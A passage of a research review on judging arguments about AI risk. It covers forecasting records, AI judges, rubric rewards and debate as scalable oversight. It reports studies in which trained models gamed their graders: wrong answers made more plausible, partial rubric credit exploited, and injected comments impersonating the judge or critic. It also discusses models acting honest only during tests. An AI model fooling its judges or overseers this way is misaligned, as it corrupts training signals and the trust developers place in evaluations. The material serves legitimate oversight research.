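| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system | 29 (64.4%) |

With so few pairs, the system's score has a margin of error of about 14 points. The comparison is stronger evidence that the task is hard for experts than that the system is much better than they are.

The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. That is only slightly more often than five people flipping coins, who would agree with their majority about 69% of the time because each person's own vote counts toward it. The experts' answers on this task were also no more accurate than coin flips.

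The system's success also had little to do with argument. It reached 77% when it learned only to name the winner. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, it got 48%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a smaller difference in the same direction with a dataset of 11,488 pairs. A small model got 77.1% when it learned only to name the winner and 71.35% when it learned to explain its choice. A laboratory could use such a model to decide which experiments to run first. But the model's record wouldn't show that it can weigh an argument, and the model wouldn't give the people relying on it any reasons they could examine.

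Models can also predict the results of particular experiments with moderate success. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.61, while random variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of that gap. The tasks were deliberately easy to verify, unlike most safety questions.

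In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents proposed 415 small experiments and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold they set. Their Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such experiments passed. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the plans, forecast about as well as the agent that designed the experiments. The study had no human comparison.

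Brier scores from different questions are hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 on its own experiments, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222 on its own. But Astra set stricter thresholds, and its results passed only 20% of the time, against 55% for Fable's. Someone who knew those rates and gave them as the forecast every time would have scored 0.16 on Astra's questions and 0.25 on Fable's. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the difference in their questions.

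### Tests on AI safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test built from pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers would agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

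Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, so people would agree less often on an ordinary pair. More importantly, the answer key records preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which was more useful. The model falls short of the researchers' taste, but the test can't show how good that taste is. Wen and colleagues' experts also had relevant experience, and they did no better than chance when their judgments were checked against results.

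A smaller test, *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, hid the follow-up experiments in four AI safety papers and had models guess them. With up to 64 guesses each, the models together found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. This measures whether a model would plan the same experiments as the authors, not how well it would predict the results or judge what they mean for more capable AI.

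### When the model may already know the answer

Tests on past events are quick because the answers already exist, but a model may have read those answers in training or may find them with a search tool. Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and their search tool returned only papers from before that date. They also tried 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of these ideas. The system got 21 pairs right, or 63.6%. This is the cleanest test in the study, but its margin of error is about 16 points, so the result could be due to chance.

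Leaks can be hard to detect. In the test with hidden experiments, two models reported recognizing a paper, but a commenter pointed out that it had appeared after their training data ended. The post's author then checked whether models could name each paper's authors from its title. Some of the matches were common surnames such as Li and Wang, which a model could easily guess.

ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about the future. Epoch AI notes that this removes any risk that the answers were in the training data. However, the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, which is acceptable for next month's share prices but not for a catastrophe that people want to prevent.

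### From next year to 2100

A forecaster's excellent record on questions that resolve within a year supports her estimate of AI risk only if her accuracy comes from good reasoning rather than a habit that happens to suit short questions. Her skill also has to hold up for forecasts that span decades, and she has to reason as carefully about claims that events won't soon test.

There is good reason to think some forecasting skill would carry over to AI risk. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, found that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate and that intelligence predicts accuracy, which suggests a lasting ability. Checking how often similar things have happened, noticing contrary evidence and telling a 2% chance from a 20% one are useful for almost any question. Forecasts about AI can also be scored year by year, so someone with a badly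 mistaken picture of its future should start scoring poorly well before 2100. This is a limited test, but people with no forecasting record haven't passed it.

But the tournament's results suggest that forecasters can earn a good short-term record by expecting little to change. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Such a record can't settle whether AI will break with past trends, which is much of what sceptics and worried researchers disagree about. There is also no good evidence on how forecasting skill holds up over time. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found too many confounding factors for confident conclusions.

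Some claims about AI risk imply almost nothing about the next few years. Suppose a researcher believes that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well until it could take control. She and a sceptic might make the same forecasts for every benchmark score and safety test until then, and so earn identical Brier scores. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even one of the best short-term questions that participants could find would barely have narrowed their disagreement. Forecasts about advanced AI also lack a reference class that could replace a direct test. The forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

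A forecasting record is therefore most useful for the parts of an argument about AI risk that concern the pace of progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would be safe. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the experts will have forecast AI progress better, but people could still disagree about the danger.

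## Can AI judges make the grading cheap?

Forecasting records don't cover most arguments about very capable AI, and few people can grade these arguments well. A large training run might need a million grades, which would take one expert about 83 years of working time. A developer could instead collect a few hundred expert ratings, train a language model to imitate them, and have this AI judge grade everything else.

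AI judges would make the grading cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured the cost of having a model decide which of two answers is better. A million decisions would cost about $1,500 with a typical 2026 language model, and about $40 with a typical *typed decision model*, which gives a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Establishing whether the grades are any good is harder, especially once developers train a model to earn high grades.

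### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an August 2026 attempt to train an AI judge using expert ratings from Cooper and colleagues' dataset. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba.

A model that rates a critique usually writes out its reasoning and ends with a number. The number varies from run to run, so researchers have to average several runs. This format also makes training difficult, because the experts gave many scores but wrote few explanations for a model to imitate. The project therefore had the model answer with a single digit from 0 to 9 and calculated the rating from the probabilities the model assigns to the ten digits. If the model assigns 60% to 7, 30% to 6 and 10% to 2, its rating is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.2. This takes one step of computation and gives the same result every time.

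Training then moves those probabilities toward a target spread around the expert's score. If *y* is that score on the same scale, the target for digit *d* is proportional to:

*exp(−(d − y)² / 2σ²)*

Here *σ* sets the width of the spread. With a score of 3 and a *σ* of 1, for example, the target is about 40% for 3, 24% each for 2 and 4, 5% each for 1 and 5, and almost nothing for the rest. Training then penalizes a near miss only slightly, which is sensible because the experts' own scores are uncertain. The spread also keeps the model from matching the average without giving any probability to the scores near it. A model trained only to get the average right could reach 4.5 by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 9.

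The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. They trained a copy of Qwen on each training set for three passes and tested it on critiques it hadn't seen. Training lowered the ranking error of all five copies, which penalizes a judge for putting two critiques of the same text in the wrong order. The copies closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, which could reason before answering, and often matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

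On one of the five splits, the researchers also tried twelve passes:

| Ranking error on unseen critiques | English | Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained Qwen** | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| **After three passes** | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| **After twelve passes** | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer run halved the error with only 262 rated critiques. At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating them would take an expert 22 to 66 hours. The trained model may have come close to Opus 4.8, which had an error of 0.050, but that figure comes from a separate small evaluation, and the longer run covered only one split.

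Most of the improvement was on worthless critiques, especially the model-written ones that the untrained Qwen had often rated 0.9 or higher. The longer run also suggests that the mixed results on Mandarin translations came partly from stopping after three passes.

The improvement held up when the critiques were reworded, but consistency under rewording doesn't show that a judge is accurate. The untrained model also gave almost the same rating to a critique and its rewording, even though it had overrated many worthless critiques.

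The test critiques also came from the same collection, and mostly the same person rated them, so the judge may have learned her habits. More importantly, nobody had written these critiques to get a high score from this judge. The researchers see training a model against the judge as a natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

### Rewards from a checklist

A judge may do better with several narrow questions than with one broad one. In *rubric-based rewards*, someone writes a list of criteria for each task, a judge decides whether a response meets each of them, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the formula as:

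*r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ*

Here *cⱼ* is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *wⱼ* is the criterion's weight. They used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose the task is to explain what an honesty test on a current model says about a stronger one. The criteria might be that the response states what the test measured (essential), names a relevant difference between the two models (important), suggests a follow-up (optional) and avoids claiming proof (pitfall). A response that does everything except suggest a follow-up gets 2.6 / 2.9, or about 0.90.

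Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. The judge for the best version read an entire checklist and gave a single score, which worked better than adding up fixed weights for each item.

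The source of the criteria mattered too. On part of HealthBench, models trained with human-written criteria scored 34.8%. Models trained with AI-written criteria scored 35.9% if the AI had seen a good reference answer and 32.0% if it hadn't. Conceptual questions about AI risk have no answer key, so experts would have to write what they consider good reference answers, and their mistakes would carry over into the criteria.

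*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to safety research. It used AI to extract 6,872 research goals from published machine learning papers, along with ten grading criteria for each. The model Qwen3-30B saw only the goal and wrote a research plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the criteria, which made grading easier than writing.

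Machine learning experts then checked whether the plans had improved. For each of 100 goals, three of the 25 experts compared plans from before and after training, spending 45 minutes on each comparison. The work took 225 hours in total.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is more thorough and robust? | 72.5% |
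| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This is good evidence that a cheap AI judge can teach a model something that people value, but weaker evidence that the plans would work, because nobody carried them out. When other specialists tried to predict which of two research ideas had done better, they were no more accurate than chance.

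Goel and colleagues also saw the judge begin to fail. Its scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker judge to score them too highly. The researchers used the version of the model from step 100. They could choose when to stop by comparing the two judges' scores, but a company training the most capable model in the world wouldn't have a stronger judge to compare against.

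### The best of 200

Suppose a judge passes every good argument but also passes 2% of bad ones. If it checks a single bad argument, it has a 2% chance of being wrong. Now suppose a developer has a model write 200 arguments and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 200 are bad, the judge will pass four on average, and the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

If some of the arguments are good, the outcome depends on how the judge scores its mistakes. The table gives the chance that the developer ends up with a bad argument:

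| Good arguments among the 200 | Mistakes score the same as good arguments | Mistakes score higher than good arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 98% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% |

The judge in the middle column is still useful. With ten good arguments, its pick is bad 26% of the time, compared with 95% for a random pick, but 26% is much worse than a 2% error rate suggests. The judge in the last column scores a polished mistake above a plain good argument, so even a hundred good arguments barely help.

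Picking from 200 attempts finds only the mistakes that happen to turn up, while training makes them more common. If only one attempt in a group fools the judge, the usual training formula rewards it as strongly as it would reward the only correct proof. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training can raise both quality and bias, and it produces reward hacking when it raises bias instead of quality.

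When the scorer is flawed, choosing from more attempts therefore tends to improve results at first and then make them worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this pattern as common in earlier experiments.

A judge can also do well in tests but be of little use for choosing between answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would accept. But when it picked the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from recognizing that some prompts get better answers than others, which doesn't help a judge choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave identical scores to about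 two thirds of the pairs of answers.

The same problem could affect the LMCA scores in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, because they use a correlation across all critiques. A model could gain points by recognizing which positions attract weak critiques, even if it ordered the critiques of each position badly. The older ranking error avoids this, so it is a better guide for training or selecting with a judge. Landesberg also found a partial remedy, which is to have the judge compare answers directly. In a test with two answers per prompt, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved with GPT-5 from 21% to 61%.

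### What sways a judge

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges pairs of answers in which the wrong one had some irrelevant attraction. The correct answer was plainer or, in the test of confidence, more hesitant. Each test had 500 pairs, and the table shows how often the judge still chose correctly:

| Attraction of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4 26B |
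|---|---|---|
| **Invented citations** | 78.8% | 51.0% |
| **Greater length** | 94.0% | 76.4% |
| **Professional formatting** | 97.6% | 91.2% |
| **Confident wording** | 99.0% | 92.8% |

Confident wording hardly affected the stronger model's judgments. But these questions had clear factual answers, and a judge that knows the answer can ignore the wording. Yin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to subjective tasks. On a question about superhuman AI, a judge has no known answer to compare the response with, so presentation could affect its judgment more.

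Only some biases shrink as models improve. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and counted how many more verdicts per hundred changed than when they repeated the question without swapping. The difference was 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026. Emotional tone and invented citations affected the newer judges as much as the older ones. Decision models were especially sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewrite may also have made the answer less clear.

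Biases can also differ in direction. In Yin and colleagues' tests, judges favoured answers with invented citations, but in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, such citations often turned judges against the better answer. That may be sound judgement, since some of the citations were implausible. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama favoured longer answers while Claude favoured shorter ones. Developers therefore can't rely on a standard correction and have to test the judge they plan to use.

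A judge may also favour its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models in 9,312 judgements. A family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. Comparing judges on the same answers matters because a strong family's judge could otherwise look biased for correctly favouring better answers. Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts on coding tests right, yet it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

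In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. Familiarity seems to explain part of the bias, since Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own model family much better than other text.

This bias matters most when a benchmark compares models from different companies. In training that compares a model's attempts with one another, the bias cancels out if the judge favours every attempt by its own model family equally. But if the judge favours the attempts that sound most familiar, the bias doesn't cancel out, and the model would learn to write more like them.

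### When scores rise and the work gets worse

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on grade-school math, with its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model had to answer without written reasoning, so it got only about 20% of the problems right. Training raised the share of answers that it judged correct from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The new wrong answers were more plausible, but not longer or better formatted, and judges from other model families also accepted more of them.

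The gap between the judged score and the true score can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the models reason, they got 76–88% right and the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. A judge is therefore most exploitable on questions the model usually gets wrong, and nobody knows how often models get conceptual questions wrong.

Zhou found that a judge grading math accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. Merely telling it to solve the problem again left the figure at 71.9%. But committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can check whether the two answers match. Two people can both argue well about AI risk and reach opposite conclusions, so a judge that compared their conclusions with its own would reward agreement instead of reasoning.

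Checklists are also weak because a model can exploit either the judge or the list. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training models on medical and science questions and having three stronger AI judges apply the same criteria. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Often the judge had given credit when the response met only part of a criterion, or for a point the response never made.

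Using a better judge did not solve the second problem. The three strong judges preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90% of the checklists' weight went to including things, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% to avoiding errors and other faults.

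The comparison relies entirely on AI judges, so it can't prove that the responses got worse, but the explanation is convincing. It is easy to list the considerations an essay on AI risk should mention, but very hard to list every way it could be subtly wrong. Goel and colleagues capped the length of the plans and stopped training early, which may partly explain why their experts saw better results.

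### Checking the judge

Experts can regularly grade a sample of the model's output during training. At ten minutes each, 100 arguments take about 17 hours and give a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points on the share that are good, which is easily enough to detect a gap like the one between 94% and 20%. The sample should include the highest-scoring arguments, because the best-of-200 example shows that mistakes are concentrated there. The new ratings can also be used in the judge's next round of training, which makes fresh checks the most useful remedy. But they work only while the experts can still spot the errors, and training on human approval has already produced wrong answers that people found more convincing.

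Using several judges seems an obvious way to save the experts' time, but it adds less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

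*k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13). Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on a second dataset it did worse than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

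Panels help in some cases. The 21 judge set-ups in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge. Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduce self-preference without eliminating it. Panels protect less well against a model trained to fool judges. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of judges from three model families, which had to agree unanimously, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. An answer that fools one judge tends to fool the others, so a developer should not count unanimous approval as three separate confirmations.

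Developers can also test a judge on deliberately misleading arguments before relying on it. Cooper and colleagues' dataset already allows some of this testing, since it includes critiques that AI judges had wrongly rated highly. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly uses adversarial answers to find and repair defects in checklists before training. Yin and colleagues found that specifically warning Opus 4.6 about appeals to authority raised its accuracy on invented citations from 78.8% to 90.6%. Asking it to review its own verdict raised accuracy only to 84.4%, and its reviews often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still called the verdict unbiased.

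A fixed test covers only tricks someone has already thought of, while training keeps searching for new ones. A tougher test would be to train a second model to write bad arguments that the judge scores highly, have experts grade the most successful ones, and add those to the judge's training data. Experts could also take sound arguments and plant a flaw in each, so they know the correct verdict without having to settle the question itself. A judge that passed many such rounds would be much safer to train against than one that had only matched old ratings. It could still miss mistakes the experts don't recognize, such as a shared but false assumption about how far more capable AI will behave.

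## Can debate between AIs help people judge arguments?

A single AI judge has to notice every flaw in an argument by itself. In a debate, a second AI earns reward for pointing out flaws, and the judge only has to decide whether they are real.

Debate is one of several methods of *scalable oversight*, which use AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes some of the others. In iterated amplification, the training signal for a hard question comes from combining answers to easier subquestions. Another method is weak-to-strong supervision, which Burns and colleagues tested. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline, but it also happens whenever somebody asks a chatbot for advice and then questions the reply.

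### Two AIs and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer, because an AI that expects a capable opponent should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

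The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in each setting. They also let the AIs choose their own answers, which can be the same, so that neither has to lie. Many later experiments instead assigned one debater the wrong answer.

Suppose researchers have trained a model not to lie, and Alice and Bob debate whether the method will work on a much more capable one. Alice says it will, because it reduced lying by the same amount in four models of increasing size. Bob disagrees. He has several objections but picks one, that the largest model had already seen the test questions during training. Alice replies that the researchers removed those questions from the training data. Bob says they removed only exact copies, and that 60 of the 200 questions remained with a few words changed, which Alice denies.

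The judge may know nothing about training language models, but she can compare a few pairs of questions. If the questions in each pair match, Bob wins. She can ignore the objections he left out, since he had every reason to present his strongest first.

Bob's win shows that one of Alice's four results is unreliable. It doesn't show that the method will fail on a more capable model.

### How a short debate can cover a long argument

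Suppose Alice's answer rests on a calculation with a million steps. She states the final result and the value halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then gives the value at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the judge checks only that step.

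Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge with limited time can assess one AI's answer directly if the problem's solutions are quick to check. If two AIs debate with perfect play, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go of limited length. A novice who can't evaluate the move herself can judge it by watching two perfect players finish the game and counting the score.

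The result holds only if the debaters can break every disputed step into smaller ones until the judge can check what is left, and she checks it correctly. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the mistake.

In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate," two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and a judge saw only six of the image's pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest one didn't have to commit to a digit in advance.

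### What happened when researchers tried it

Early experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a long text that the judge could not read. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrank when judges could read the text, which suggests that some of it came from the debaters looking up evidence for the judge.

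Consultancy can also be an easy baseline to beat. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions an early experiment in which the AI judge accepted the lone adviser's answer about 90% of the time. If the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, such a judge is right about half the time, regardless of the arguments. In a follow-up experiment with a better-calibrated judge, debate was still the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

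Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, including math, coding, logic and questions that involve images. On tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, and its lead over consultancy was smaller.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, adding the critic made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions in those pairings, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections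 instead of checking them.

Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. This fits poorly with the theory, which expects most of debate's benefit to come from the later rounds. However, these judges could see the whole problem and solution from the start.

The work above used debate to reach a verdict, but debate was originally proposed as a way to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model on competition-style math problems. The model learned to play both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A weaker model judged whether her answer was correct. For comparison, they also trained one model on the judge's verdicts with no critic, and another on the correct answers.

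| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, which is only two percentage points. More importantly, training with a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, accuracy fell as the model learned to fool the judge, most often by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training.

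In preliminary runs with no word limit, however, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. Their 150-word limit worked, but it leaves little room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the damage.

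People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. The judges answered before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

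| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance. By design, about half the participants held a mistaken view of the general topic, which helps explain the low starting accuracy. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but people's accuracy afterward, 57.6%, was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, or about 100 each, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

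Every experiment described so far used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed them to tell whether debate had worked.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the million-step example, Bob could say which half of Alice's calculation contained the mistake. But debaters with ordinary limits may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*.

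They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that computers can quickly show isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these must be false, but to say which, she would have to know something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof has a mistake somewhere without saying where, so the two positions look much alike to the judge.

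A judge would probably see through this particular trick. Barnes and Christiano were more troubled by their experiments with human debaters, in which it seemed possible to build such an argument for every physics question they studied. The debater keeps adding relevant-sounding claims that are probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After ten independent claims of this kind in support of a wrong answer, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, but even the debater doesn't know which claims are false.

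Checking steps at random doesn't help a judge much. If one step in a thousand-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding it. She could refuse to trust any long argument that a single error would invalidate, but many honest arguments have that form. If an argument depends on 30 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has only a 74% chance of being sound. If each step has a 96% chance, that falls to 29%.

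### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the judge can assess what remains.

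Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the RSA example, he can give each of the two claims a 50% probability. If Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, she can only guess which probability is too low, so on average she gains nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities without much more computing power than Alice uses.

Even when Alice is right, she can win only if she has a *stable* argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the verdict on the main claim. Otherwise Bob could defeat a true claim by slightly changing every probability. A mistake in the definition of stability invalidated the main theorem of an earlier version, but the researchers have since corrected it. Because it requires stability, the method tends to reject good arguments, which is safer than accepting bad ones but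 can make it useless for some questions.

Arguments from today's experiments to much smarter models may often be unstable. The case for applying the weak-to-strong result to superhuman models had a 51% chance of holding when each of its three premises had an 80% chance. If Bob lowers each premise to 75%, the case's chance falls to 42%, so a five-point change in each premise moves the conclusion from "probably" to "probably not". A claim that is true if most of eleven independent pieces of evidence hold up is more stable. Its probability stays above 99.9% whether each piece has a 95% or a 90% chance of holding up.

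Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes praised the proof but didn't think it was much evidence about whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. She read the stability condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving added that the prover and the estimator must know roughly the same things, because a much stronger prover could hide a flaw from the estimator.

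*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that handles the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile or dispute one of its subclaims. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has about a one in four chance of hitting one by picking at random. Eleven random picks would expose an error about 96% of the time. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single error would overturn her case and Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him win by pointing out that her case is fragile.

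Li and colleagues also prove that no method for these problems can do fundamentally better if it uses people's verdicts without assuming anything about how they reach them. Any further theoretical gain would need a model of how people judge.

AI systems may not learn to play these games as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, and it did not learn to argue truthfully. Because the model was so small, this result is weak evidence about larger ones.

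### When there is nothing at the bottom to check

Alice and Bob's debate about honesty training ended with two lists of questions because Bob chose an objection that the lists could settle. He could instead have objected that a far more capable model would recognize the tests and behave honestly only during them. Alice might answer that a model trained for honesty would have no reason to do so. They would then have to argue about what aims such training produces in a model that nobody has built. Splitting that dispute into parts yields more claims of the same kind, so a judge who has to stop somewhere will fall back on her own opinion.

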